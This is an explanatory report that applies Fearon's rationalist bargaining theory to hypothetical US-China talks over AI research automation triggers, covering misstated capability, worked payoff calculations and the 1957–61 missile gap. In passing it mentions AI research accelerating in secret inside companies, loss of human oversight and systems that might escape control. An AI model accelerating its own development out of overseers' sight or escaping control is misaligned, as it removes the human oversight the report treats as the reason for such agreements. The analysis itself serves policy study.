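# Private information and bluffing in negotiations over AI research automation triggers

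## What AI research automation triggers are and why states bargain over them

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI research and development, including writing code, running training experiments and deciding which experiments get computing time. Observers measure it by the share of the work that AI systems do or by how much they speed up the research. A trigger is an agreed milestone in this automation at which duties under an agreement begin. For example, two governments might agree that once AI systems do four fifths of the research work at any leading developer in either country, that developer must admit inspectors and move part of its computing power to other uses.

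As of early December 2026, no states have agreed on a trigger. Triggers are of interest because automated research might accelerate itself, with each model speeding up the construction of the next. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, says this could be dangerous because it could make risks arrive sooner, perhaps much sooner, and reduce human oversight of the work. A state may therefore want a limit but prefer that it fall mainly on others. Each state also knows more about its own progress than its rival does, and may gain by misstating it.

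To explain wars, political scientists developed a theory of bargaining under these conditions. Much of it goes back to James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). No published model of trigger negotiations appears to exist, so the general results below come from Fearon's article, and the AI examples and all their numbers are worked applications of those results.

### What the parties would have to settle

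A trigger agreement needs a milestone, a way of measuring it, a set of duties, and a rule about who bears them.

The parties can define the milestone by the share of research work that AI systems do or by how much research speeds up, and these measures can diverge. If AI systems do 80 percent of the work instantly and people do the other 20 percent at the old pace, research runs five times as fast. At 90 percent it runs ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times, so most of the acceleration comes from the last few percentage points. If the parties count every task equally, AI systems could do "90 percent of tasks" with hardly any acceleration, because the remaining tenth might take up most of the researchers' time.

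The existing evidence shows the same gap. On share, IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI will do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. It also cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that full automation could come as early as 2028. There was less evidence on speed-up. Anthropic's benchmarks placed its recent Mythos models on a steeper trendline, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration in its benchmarks as of August 2026. Two governments looking at the same public record that month could have sincerely disagreed about whether a speed-up milestone was near.

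A dispute of that kind would end up being about measurement. A developer can report its own figures, an outside tester can set tasks, or inspectors can look at how a laboratory uses its computers. Some parts of research are easier to test than others. IFP separates software engineering, where timed tasks show clear AI progress, from "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth trying, where it finds the evidence less clear. A milestone that depended on taste would be easier to dispute. Such details have mattered a great deal in nuclear diplomacy. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 a single number captured the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban.

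The duties could range from making a phone call to halting research. IFP proposes an "if-then" policy between these extremes. Governments would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, policy would give it incentives to move computing power and staff from those activities to spreading existing AI capabilities or to research that makes further automation safer. AI could still improve much faster under this design than it does today.

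The agreement must also specify whom the duties bind. Suppose American laboratories cross the milestone first. The agreement might bind only the United States until China crosses too, or it might bind both countries as soon as either does. Under the first rule, the leader slows down while its rival catches up. Under the second, a country takes on duties tied to a level of automation that it has not reached and may doubt the other has reached. IFP asks that any measure avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries. This is a sensible criterion, but the two negotiators would disagree about which rules meet it.

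A state can make a concession on one of these points in return for a gain on another. It might accept an early milestone if the duties are light, or heavy duties if the milestone is late. The terms can therefore be finely adjusted, which matters for the theory.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, by IFP's count, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". That request could cover many different policies, and IFP's if-then thresholds are an attempt to make it specific. The thresholds are advice to American policymakers, not a draft treaty. Of the report's 23 recommendations, one concerns talks with China. It calls for Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing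 to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. Several others would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead.

The dialogue dates from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two countries agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American side calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would notify the other about. Most of the work of negotiating a trigger would be defining the event that sets it off.

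Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the US-China dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A bilateral trigger need not involve a global regulator, but inspectors and binding duties would be close enough to what Kratsios rejected to make it hard for Washington to accept.

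The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate against its safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Euronews' headline that day, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), portrayed more disagreement between the two leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention that agreement.

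The most recent assessment is *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), published on 1 December. Thorbecke was unimpressed by the summit. Trump had spoken of "joint guardrails" but given no details. Thorbecke found more movement among Chinese companies and officials. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, will require international cooperation, and a Chinese government framework published in September now lists loss of control among the risks of AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government has publicly mentioned an AI research automation milestone.

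### Why a costly race leaves room for a deal

Fearon asks why the two sides in a dispute go to war when both know beforehand that they will lose something by fighting. Whatever division of territory or influence the war produces, both would have done better to agree to it at the start and avoid the losses. An explanation therefore has to show what stopped them from reaching such a settlement. It isn't enough to say that states sometimes gain from war, or that no world government exists to forbid it.

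The same puzzle applies to a race, in which the states reach no agreement and both develop AI without joint limits. Suppose a leader and a rival compete for a stake worth 1, perhaps the economic and military advantage of getting to very capable AI first. The leader has a 0.7 chance of winning. Racing reduces each side's expected payoff by 0.1 because of spending, accidents, and the danger of building systems that nobody can control. For now, both sides know all these numbers.

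In a race, the leader expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.6 and the rival expects 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.2. A state's expected payoff from racing is its fallback, the least it will accept in a deal. The rival will accept any share above 0.2, so the leader must get less than 0.8. Both states are therefore better off with any division that gives the leader between 0.6 and 0.8 than with racing, and these divisions make up the bargaining range.

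| Leader's share in the deal | Leader's gain over racing | Rival's gain over racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| 0.85 | +0.25 | −0.05 |

The two gains add up to 0.2 in every row because the deal saves the combined cost of the race and the parties divide that saving. In Fearon's general version, state A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are c_A and c_B. The bargaining range for A's share runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the sum of the costs, so it exists whenever both costs are positive, however lopsided the contest. A leader with a 0.95 chance of winning can still gain from a deal, though only from a very favorable one.

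A "share of the stake" is an abstraction. A treaty would set it through the terms of the trigger, not as a number like 0.7. An early milestone that binds only the country that crosses it gives the leader a low share. A late milestone, or duties that fall on both countries at once, lets the leader keep most of its advantage.

The result depends on three assumptions. There must be a true probability of winning, even if the parties estimate it differently. The parties must not enjoy gambling for its own sake (if they dislike risk, the range gets wider). And the stake must be divisible. Fearon allows that an indivisible stake could explain a war, but doubts that it often does, since states can pay each other, link issues, or take turns. Indivisibility is a more serious worry for triggers than his doubt suggests. Milestones and duties are easy to adjust, but if being first to some capability settles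 everything, no milestone quite corresponds to 0.7 of the stake. Side payments, for instance in chips or market access, would have to make up the difference.

### Why a motive to lie matters more than ignorance

Parties may miss a deal that is better for both because they disagree about who is ahead. Such disagreement can remove the bargaining range. In Fearon's example, two players divide $100, but each can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum. If their chances are even, each expects $30 from fighting, and many divisions give both players more than that. If each player is sure it will win, each expects $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much.

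In the AI example, suppose the leader puts its own chance of winning at 0.8 and the rival puts its own at 0.5. Their fallbacks become 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 1.1, more than there is to share. A deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to less than 1 plus the combined harm from racing. Here the limit is 1.2, and the estimates add up to 1.3. A deal can survive some mutual optimism, and the more dangerous both sides believe the race to be, the more optimism it can survive.

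But the difference in estimates also needs explaining. Fearon borrows an argument from the game theorist John Harsanyi that two rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. If their estimates differ, at least one must have private information, something it knows about itself that the other can only estimate. The leader and the rival could describe their models to each other, which would bring their estimates together and let them see the bargaining range again. Since a race would hurt both, both seem to have a reason to do this. So private information can't be the whole cause, and the explanation has to lie in whatever keeps the parties from disclosing it.

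Harsanyi's standard, that rational people with the same information should reach the same beliefs, is strict, and AI forecasting fits it poorly. Fearon acknowledges that analysts in different countries may read the same complicated evidence differently, but he sets the possibility aside because it falls outside his definition of rationality. It probably deserves more weight for AI research automation, because well-informed people with much the same data disagree about how much acceleration to expect. Even when both sides are honest, talking does less to resolve these disagreements than ones caused by private information.

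On Fearon's account, rational parties don't disclose the truth because each could get a better deal by misrepresenting it. In the earlier example, a rival that believes the leader's chance is 0.7 will concede up to 0.8 of the stake. If the leader can persuade it that the figure is 0.85, the rival will concede up to 0.95. Each hundredth that the leader adds to the rival's estimate is worth up to a hundredth of the stake, and the leader needs only words to add it. A leader with much poorer prospects would make the same claim. Game theorists call the possible versions of a state that its rival cannot tell apart, such as a strong leader and a weak one, its types. A claim that requires no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check is called cheap talk. When every type would make the same claim, the rival learns nothing from hearing it.

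The possibility of a bluff, a deliberate misstatement of capability, can prevent a deal even when nobody is bluffing. The rival can't tell a leader that truthfully reports a strong position from one that is exaggerating, so it discounts the report and offers terms that would satisfy a weaker leader. The strong leader rejects them, and the two race even though other terms would have suited both. If the leader can be only one of two types, strong or weak, a short calculation shows when the rival will risk that rejection. A state that wants to delay its duties under a trigger has a reason to bluff in the other direction, by understating how far its automation has gone.

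Fearon's second main cause is the commitment problem, in which one side will later have reason to break a deal that both sides like now. This problem can prevent agreement even when neither side has private information.

### What changes when the fallback is a race

Unlike a war, an AI race produces benefits as well as damage. IFP counts faster economic growth and new cures among the possible benefits of more advanced AI, and a government may expect to gain from racing even after allowing for accidents. A bargaining range can still exist, because its width is the sum of the two sides' expected losses from racing, with a gain counted as a negative loss. Suppose the leader expects a net benefit of 0.05 from the race itself, which raises its fallback to 0.75, while the rival still expects to lose 0.1. Both sides would still prefer a deal that gives the leader a share between 0.75 and 0.8. If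 the rival instead expected to lose less than 0.05, no deal would be better than racing for both sides, and their failure to agree would need no further explanation.

Also, only the costs that the deal prevents count toward the bargaining range. A trigger with light duties and poor measurement leaves much of the danger in place. If it removed only a fifth of each side's cost in the example, the range would be 0.04 wide instead of 0.2, and small disagreements would be enough to prevent a deal. A modest first agreement may therefore be harder to reach than an ambitious one, even if it is easier to draft, which is a reason for some caution about starting small.

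Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what the winner stands to gain, so two states that see little to gain from victory have a wide bargaining range. The dangers of an AI race therefore matter more, relative to the gains, if winning means a temporary lead of a few months than if it means permanent dominance. Thorbecke quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that holds this view has less room to compromise, and one that only claims to hold it can ask for better terms, so a rival has to wonder whether the claim is sincere.

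The race is also already under way, whereas a war starts only when someone decides to start it. Racing continues every day that the talks fail to produce an agreement, and the two sides' fallbacks change in the meantime. If the leader's chance rises from 0.7 to 0.8 during a year of negotiation, the bargaining range shifts from 0.6–0.8 to 0.7–0.9, and a draft that gave the leader 0.65 becomes worse for it than racing. Both governments can try to improve their fallbacks while they talk. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and, according to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

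Finally, AI progress is hard to see from outside. Satellites can count missile silos and find data centres, but they can't show how much of the research inside a data centre is done by AI systems. Published models are a weak guide to what companies have developed. Thorbecke notes that the Chinese company Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, and that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly worried about models their companies have not released. An analysis she cites found published safety reports from developers for only 3.6 percent of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Private companies hold much of the information a negotiator would want, and even their own governments may not have all of it.

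## Working out what each side knows and which way it would lie

A state's fallback depends on its chance of winning the race and on the harm it expects from racing. An analyst can work out who could bluff in trigger talks, and about what, by listing the facts that determine both and asking who knows each one. No published study seems to sort the facts for this purpose, so the table is this report's own application of the method.

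| Fact | Who probably knows it | What a rival can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of AI research now automated | The company, roughly | Company statements, tests of released models |
| Speed of progress | The company for the past, nobody for the future | Released models, after a delay |
| Unreleased models | The company | Leaks and selective announcements |
| Usable computing power | The company, and its government in part | Satellite images, chip sales, customs records |
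| How dangerous the government thinks the race is | The government | Speeches, budgets, domestic rules |
| How much cost and danger the government would accept to win | The government, until a crisis changes its mind | Past conduct, spending, export controls |

### What companies know and their governments may not

In November 2026, OpenAI published an important record of its progress that it had kept private: the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, here a sample of OpenAI's code, so a lower figure is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then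 about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The faster decline had lasted about nine months before the public could measure it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but wrote that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He wants companies to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. These limits resemble triggers, though companies would adopt them voluntarily. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve, and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data.

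A foreign government with both curves would still be missing a lot. Loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar loss because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training. Companies also divide text into units differently, which makes their loss figures hard to compare.

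For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and interviews with about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. As a result, Anthropic has all the evidence, METR has seen much of it, and everyone else has the conclusions.

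The US government may not be much better placed than the public. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the officials who know how to test advanced models mostly lack the power to act on the results, and those with the power mostly can't do the testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing these models than any other part of the government, but it relies on voluntary arrangements with developers and cannot block a release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but this is also voluntary and mainly concerns cyberattacks. Since April 2024, however, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have run classified tests of whether Anthropic's models could help someone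 build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The government can evidently learn a good deal about a narrow question when it has experts and a willing company, but it has not studied AI research automation in the same way.

The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September did little to change this. It is voluntary and relies on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). IFP thinks policymakers are poorly equipped to measure or forecast the pace of automated research, and wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

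China has a similar problem. Asia Society lists eight ministries, agencies and military bodies with a stake in the subject, along with newer technical networks, and finds that none has clear authority to act as evaluator. Beijing can presumably compel a Chinese company to answer questions more easily than Washington can compel an American one, but it would still need people who could tell whether the answers were true.

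The standard bargaining model treats a state as a single actor that knows its own strength. In these negotiations, a negotiator may be passing on what a company has told the government. The company might exaggerate its progress when it is raising money and play it down when it expects regulation. A government that repeats a false figure in good faith isn't bluffing, but it still misleads the other side. An analyst should therefore ask where a government got its figure and what the company stood to gain from it.

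### What each side must estimate about the other

Outsiders usually measure the American lead by comparing released models. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Even the true figure for released models would leave a negotiator uncertain, because companies use new models in their own research before they release them. The lead that matters for automation is therefore in models that the other side can't test.

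Estimates of Chinese computing power vary more widely, partly because some of it arrives illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and satellites can find data centres but can't show who their customers are.

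The dispute over Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, involved both problems. Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies. He also said that it had used more of these chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The word "likely" suggests that Washington had found out about the chips but was not sure what Moonshot did with them. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) replied that there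 was no good evidence for such claims.

Moonshot knows which chips it used, but it is not public whether Beijing knew. The chips would matter in a negotiation because stricter enforcement would lower China's fallback more if Chinese developers depend on restricted chips. Both governments also had a reason to slant the facts. Washington's case for export controls is stronger if Chinese successes rely on American chips and models, while a Chinese developer seems more impressive if it did the work with less.

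Nobody can photograph or benchmark the items in the last two rows of the table. A government's real opinion of the danger may exist only in the minds of a few officials, who may disagree with each other. Rivals have to infer it from what the government spends and what it gives up.

### Finding the direction of the lie

For each private fact, the analyst can ask whether the state holding it would gain more if its rival's estimate rose a little or fell a little. The state will be tempted to push the estimate in the direction that benefits it more. A state has two main reasons to overstate its capability and three to understate it.

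A state overstates its strength when the stronger side gets better terms, which is the case Fearon analysed. It may also do so to deter a rival that is considering sabotage, or a pressure campaign that depends on the target being weak.

A state benefits from understating its progress when it has reached the milestone, or is about to, and would have to begin its duties at once. It also benefits when it fears preventive action, meaning an attack or other harm intended to stop it before it gets stronger. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that such fears depend on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whatever the technical reality, and he lists concealing facilities as one way to avert an attack. Fearon argues in the same volume that advanced AI will not free a state from its vulnerability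 to nuclear retaliation. If he is right, an open attack on a nuclear power's laboratories would be extremely risky. Sabotage and tighter chip controls would be the more ordinary threats, and they would still give a state good reason to appear weak.

The last reason is breakout, a secret advance made while the other side keeps to the agreement. Participants in a workshop described in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) thought AI research could accelerate enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside. A state planning a breakout would want its reported figures to look ordinary.

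| Motive | Direction | Visible symptom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get better terms | Overstates | Large claims before a round of talks, with no offer to let anyone check them |
| Deter a rival | Overstates | Public demonstrations during a crisis |
| Delay duties under a trigger | Understates | Reported figures just below the milestone, disputes about definitions |
| Avoid preventive action | Understates | Talk of weakness, hidden facilities or chip purchases |
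| Hide a breakout | Understates | Flat results despite rising spending, researchers who stop publishing |

Every symptom also has innocent causes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report of August 2026 described the boost from AI to its research as significant but less than twofold. A private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it called more likely too high than too low, though it noted that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. All of this could have happened without anyone lying.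 An honest company with an estimate of 1.97 would say "below two", but so would a company at 2.3 that wanted to put off the consequences, so an analyst who finds a symptom has a reason to look there for more evidence.

The same state can have reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. Suppose that negotiators have set a milestone at 80 percent automation and are still discussing how much the leader will receive as compensation for its duties. The leader is at 75 percent. If it claims 85 percent, it will seem stronger and get extra compensation of 0.05 of the stake, but its duties will begin now instead of in a year. If it loses 0.08 from the extra year of duties, exaggerating leaves it 0.03 worse off. If it loses only 0.02, exaggerating leaves it 0.03 better off. Heavier duties and a nearer milestone therefore lead a state that would have overstated its progress to understate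 it. Later on, a negotiator may be able to design terms that use one motive to offset the other.

A state also has reasons to misstate how much it fears the race. If it seems unworried, it can hold out for better terms, and if its rival becomes more worried, the rival will concede more. Its best bargaining message is therefore that the race is dangerous for its rival but manageable for itself. Two privately alarmed governments could both send this message, and each could wrongly conclude that the other is comfortable racing.

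### Applying it to a leader and a follower

During talks over terms, the leader would usually overstate how automated its research is. It wants its rival to believe that the race is nearly lost and that any deal must preserve most of the leader's advantage. This changes if the milestone under discussion is close to the leader's true level. Once both sides sign an agreement that binds only the first country to cross the milestone, the leader has a strong reason to understate. It may then have to explain why a laboratory it described as 85 percent automated in March reports 75 percent in September, so an analyst should keep a record of claims made before the signing.

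A follower has a harder choice. It would like to seem close behind, because a leader that expects a narrow race will offer more. But if it seems too close, the leader may restrict more chips or step up its own efforts. The follower can partly avoid this problem by overstating its models and understating its chips, which makes its researchers seem very efficient and chip controls seem ineffective. An analyst therefore has to ask separately whether China is overstating or understating its models, its chips and its automation.

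The rule about whom the duties bind can reverse the follower's motive too. If an agreement binds both countries once either crosses the milestone, a follower that falsely announced a crossing would slow the leader as well as itself. It would gain whenever the leader's setback helped it more than its own duties hurt it. A treaty that relied on self-reported crossings would permit this.

### Khrushchev's missiles, 1957–61

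The best-known test of overstatement comes from nuclear weapons. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon claimed that his country had all the rockets it needed. In November 1959 he told journalists that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. He also boasted that Soviet factories made missiles like sausages. His son Sergei, a missile engineer, later recalled asking how he could say this when they had only two or three. Khrushchev answered that it only mattered that the Americans believed it.

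The R-7 was real, but it was a poor weapon because it needed hours of preparation and an enormous launch site. The Soviet Union built only about half a dozen launch pads for it. Khrushchev exaggerated the number of missiles, but people believed him because he was telling the truth about the technology. Something similar could happen with AI. A company that releases an excellent model proves that it can build one, and outsiders may then believe false claims about how automated its research is.

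Khrushchev had both motives for overstatement. He wanted to deter an American attack when the United States had far more bombers, and he wanted better terms over Berlin. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin. They stayed, and the deadline passed.

The Americans believed enough of the claims to react. In August 1958 the US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the "missile gap", and after taking office he sped up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programmes. The high estimates had other causes too. The US Air Force had its own reasons to favour them, and analysts were projecting what Soviet factories could build, not counting what they had built. Still, Khrushchev's exaggerations encouraged a stronger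 rival to build faster, which left the Soviet Union with a worse fallback than it started with. A state that overstates its AI research automation would run the same risk.

American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding a large missile force, but they had covered too little of the country to rule one out. The flights over Soviet territory ended after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960. That August the United States recovered its first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite, and this single mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at between 10 and 25. A month later Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric ended the bluff, which had lasted about four years, by announcing that even after a surprise attack the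 United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in striking first.

The Soviet exaggeration about missiles ended because analysts could count missiles in photographs. They can't count automated research that way, so an exaggeration about automation could last longer. But AI companies sell access to many of their models, and anyone can test those, whereas nobody outside the Soviet Union could test an R-7 missile.

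### Can a state bluff about what it cannot measure?

Khrushchev knew roughly how many missiles he had, but an AI company may not know how automated its research is. One could object that a government can't lie about a number nobody knows.

A lot of evidence supports the premise. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated from benchmarks an acceleration of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions that mostly fitted the data about equally well. Lorica notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Brinsa reports informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them 12 times faster at their own work, but did not agree on how much of the company's acceleration came from AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting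 harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of its four measures, which allows models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

But a state can bluff without knowing the truth, as long as it knows more than its rival. A company that thinks its speed-up is probably about two, and would be surprised by four, can still say four to a rival that has no idea. Imprecise measurement makes this easier, because the company can choose among real figures. A government could have cited Anthropic's figure of 12 to look strong or its figure of 1.4 to look weak. Companies also know some related facts exactly, such as how many chips they have and when their employees began using an unreleased model.

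The objection is right about other facts. Nobody knows whether full automation would make progress accelerate further or soon run into a bottleneck, or how likely a given system is to escape control. This shared ignorance affects bargaining differently from private information. Suppose that neither side knows whether the leader's chance of winning is 0.5 or 0.9, and both consider the two equally likely. The average is 0.7, so if racing costs each side 0.1, the bargaining range is still 0.6 to 0.8. Now suppose that the leader secretly learns which it is. If its chance is 0.9, its fallback is 0.8, and it will reject an offer of 0.7 that it would have accepted before it found out. The rival is equally uncertain in both cases, but its uncertainty causes trouble only when the leader has resolved its own.

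A practical way to distinguish private information from uncertainty that both sides share is to ask whether one side could change the other's estimate by opening its files. Disclosure recently had this effect on Davidson (2026), who explains in *Updates from METR report* that METR's findings on Anthropic made him think it much more likely that AI would soon fully automate its own research, because AI was already much better at research than he had realised. He changed his mind less about whether progress would then accelerate until it produced superintelligence, because experiments might still run short of computing power. The answer to the first question depended partly on information inside the company, while much of the answer to the second is still unknown to everyone.

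The same test can separate the questions within a single dispute. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI's sudden improvement in loss came from two years of delayed human research and unused computing power, and not necessarily from AI assistance. OpenAI could settle much of this from its records. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread still active after METR's assessment, suggests that Anthropic's progress came from a reinforcement learning gain that OpenAI had already made in 2024. Anthropic's records would help check this explanation. But no company's records can establish whether the faster pace will continue next year.

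The parties might still disagree even after complete disclosure. Toner and colleagues found that experts with different views of automated research start from different assumptions about how research works, so new data may not resolve their disagreement. In that case, joint experiments and terms that adjust to new evidence would help more than inspections. Something neither side knows can also become private information if one side runs a revealing experiment and keeps the result secret. This is a reason to agree early on a milestone and how to measure it, while neither government knows which of them the rules will favour.

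## Calculating when a bluff prevents agreement

Suppose the leader knows how far it has automated its research, but the follower does not. The follower knows only that the leader is either strong, with a 0.8 probability of winning the race, or weak, with a 0.6 probability. Racing reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and both know that. The follower makes one offer. If the leader rejects it, they race.

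The numbers are invented, but the model follows Fearon, who used a similar take-it-or-leave-it offer to show why a rational state might knowingly risk war. The strong leader expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from the race, so it accepts a share of 0.7 or more. The weak leader expects 0.5, so it accepts 0.5 or more. In a treaty, a share of 0.7 might correspond to a trigger at 90 percent automation that binds both countries, and 0.5 to a trigger at 60 percent that binds only the country that crosses it. A follower that knew whether the leader was strong or weak would offer the smallest share that leader would accept, and there would be no race.

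### Why the weak leader claims to be strong

The follower can't learn whether the leader is strong by asking, because strong and weak leaders will give the same answer. A strong leader will say that it is strong. A weak leader will say so too, because it gets 0.7 if the follower believes it and 0.5 if it admits its weakness.

The follower can't solve this by interpreting statements more cleverly, because if it offered more after one statement than after another, both types would make the statement that got the larger offer. Fearon proves more generally that, unless the state making the demand chooses among its demands at random, it will make the same demand whatever the other side says, and the risk of war won't change. His example is July 1914. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days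 later Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his government would not accept Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but Russia would have said the same if it had been bluffing.

### The follower's gamble

Only two offers are worth considering. An offer of 0.6 would be no safer than 0.5, because the strong leader would reject both and the weak leader would accept both.

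| Follower's offer to the leader | Follower's payoff if the leader is weak | Follower's payoff if the leader is strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.3 (deal) | 0.3 (deal) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (deal) | 0.1 (race) |

Let q be the probability the follower assigns to the other side being strong. On average, the low offer is worth 0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.1 × q = 0.5 − 0.4q to the follower, and the high offer is worth 0.3. The follower therefore makes the low offer whenever q is below one half. At q = 0.4, the low offer is worth 0.34, so the follower makes it knowing that the two sides will race 40 percent of the time.

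Evidence that the leader is somewhat stronger than the follower thought can make a race more likely if it isn't strong enough to change the follower's offer. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the risk of a race also rises, because the follower keeps making the low offer and more of the leaders who receive it are strong. When q is just above one half, the follower switches to the high offer and the risk drops to zero.

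For the general rule, call the difference between the two types' chances of winning the gap, here 0.2. When the low offer succeeds, the follower saves the gap. When it fails, the follower loses the joint race cost, meaning both sides' costs added together, because an offer of 0.7 would have let it keep everything that the two sides save by not racing. It gambles if (1 − q) × gap is greater than q × joint race cost, or in other words if

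q < gap / (gap + joint race cost).

With costs of 0.1 each, the cutoff is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, as before. If racing costs each side only 0.05, the cutoff rises to 0.67, and the follower gambles even when it thinks the leader is probably strong. With costs of 0.2 each, the cutoff falls to 0.33. The follower is therefore more careful when the race is more dangerous, provided it knows about the danger.

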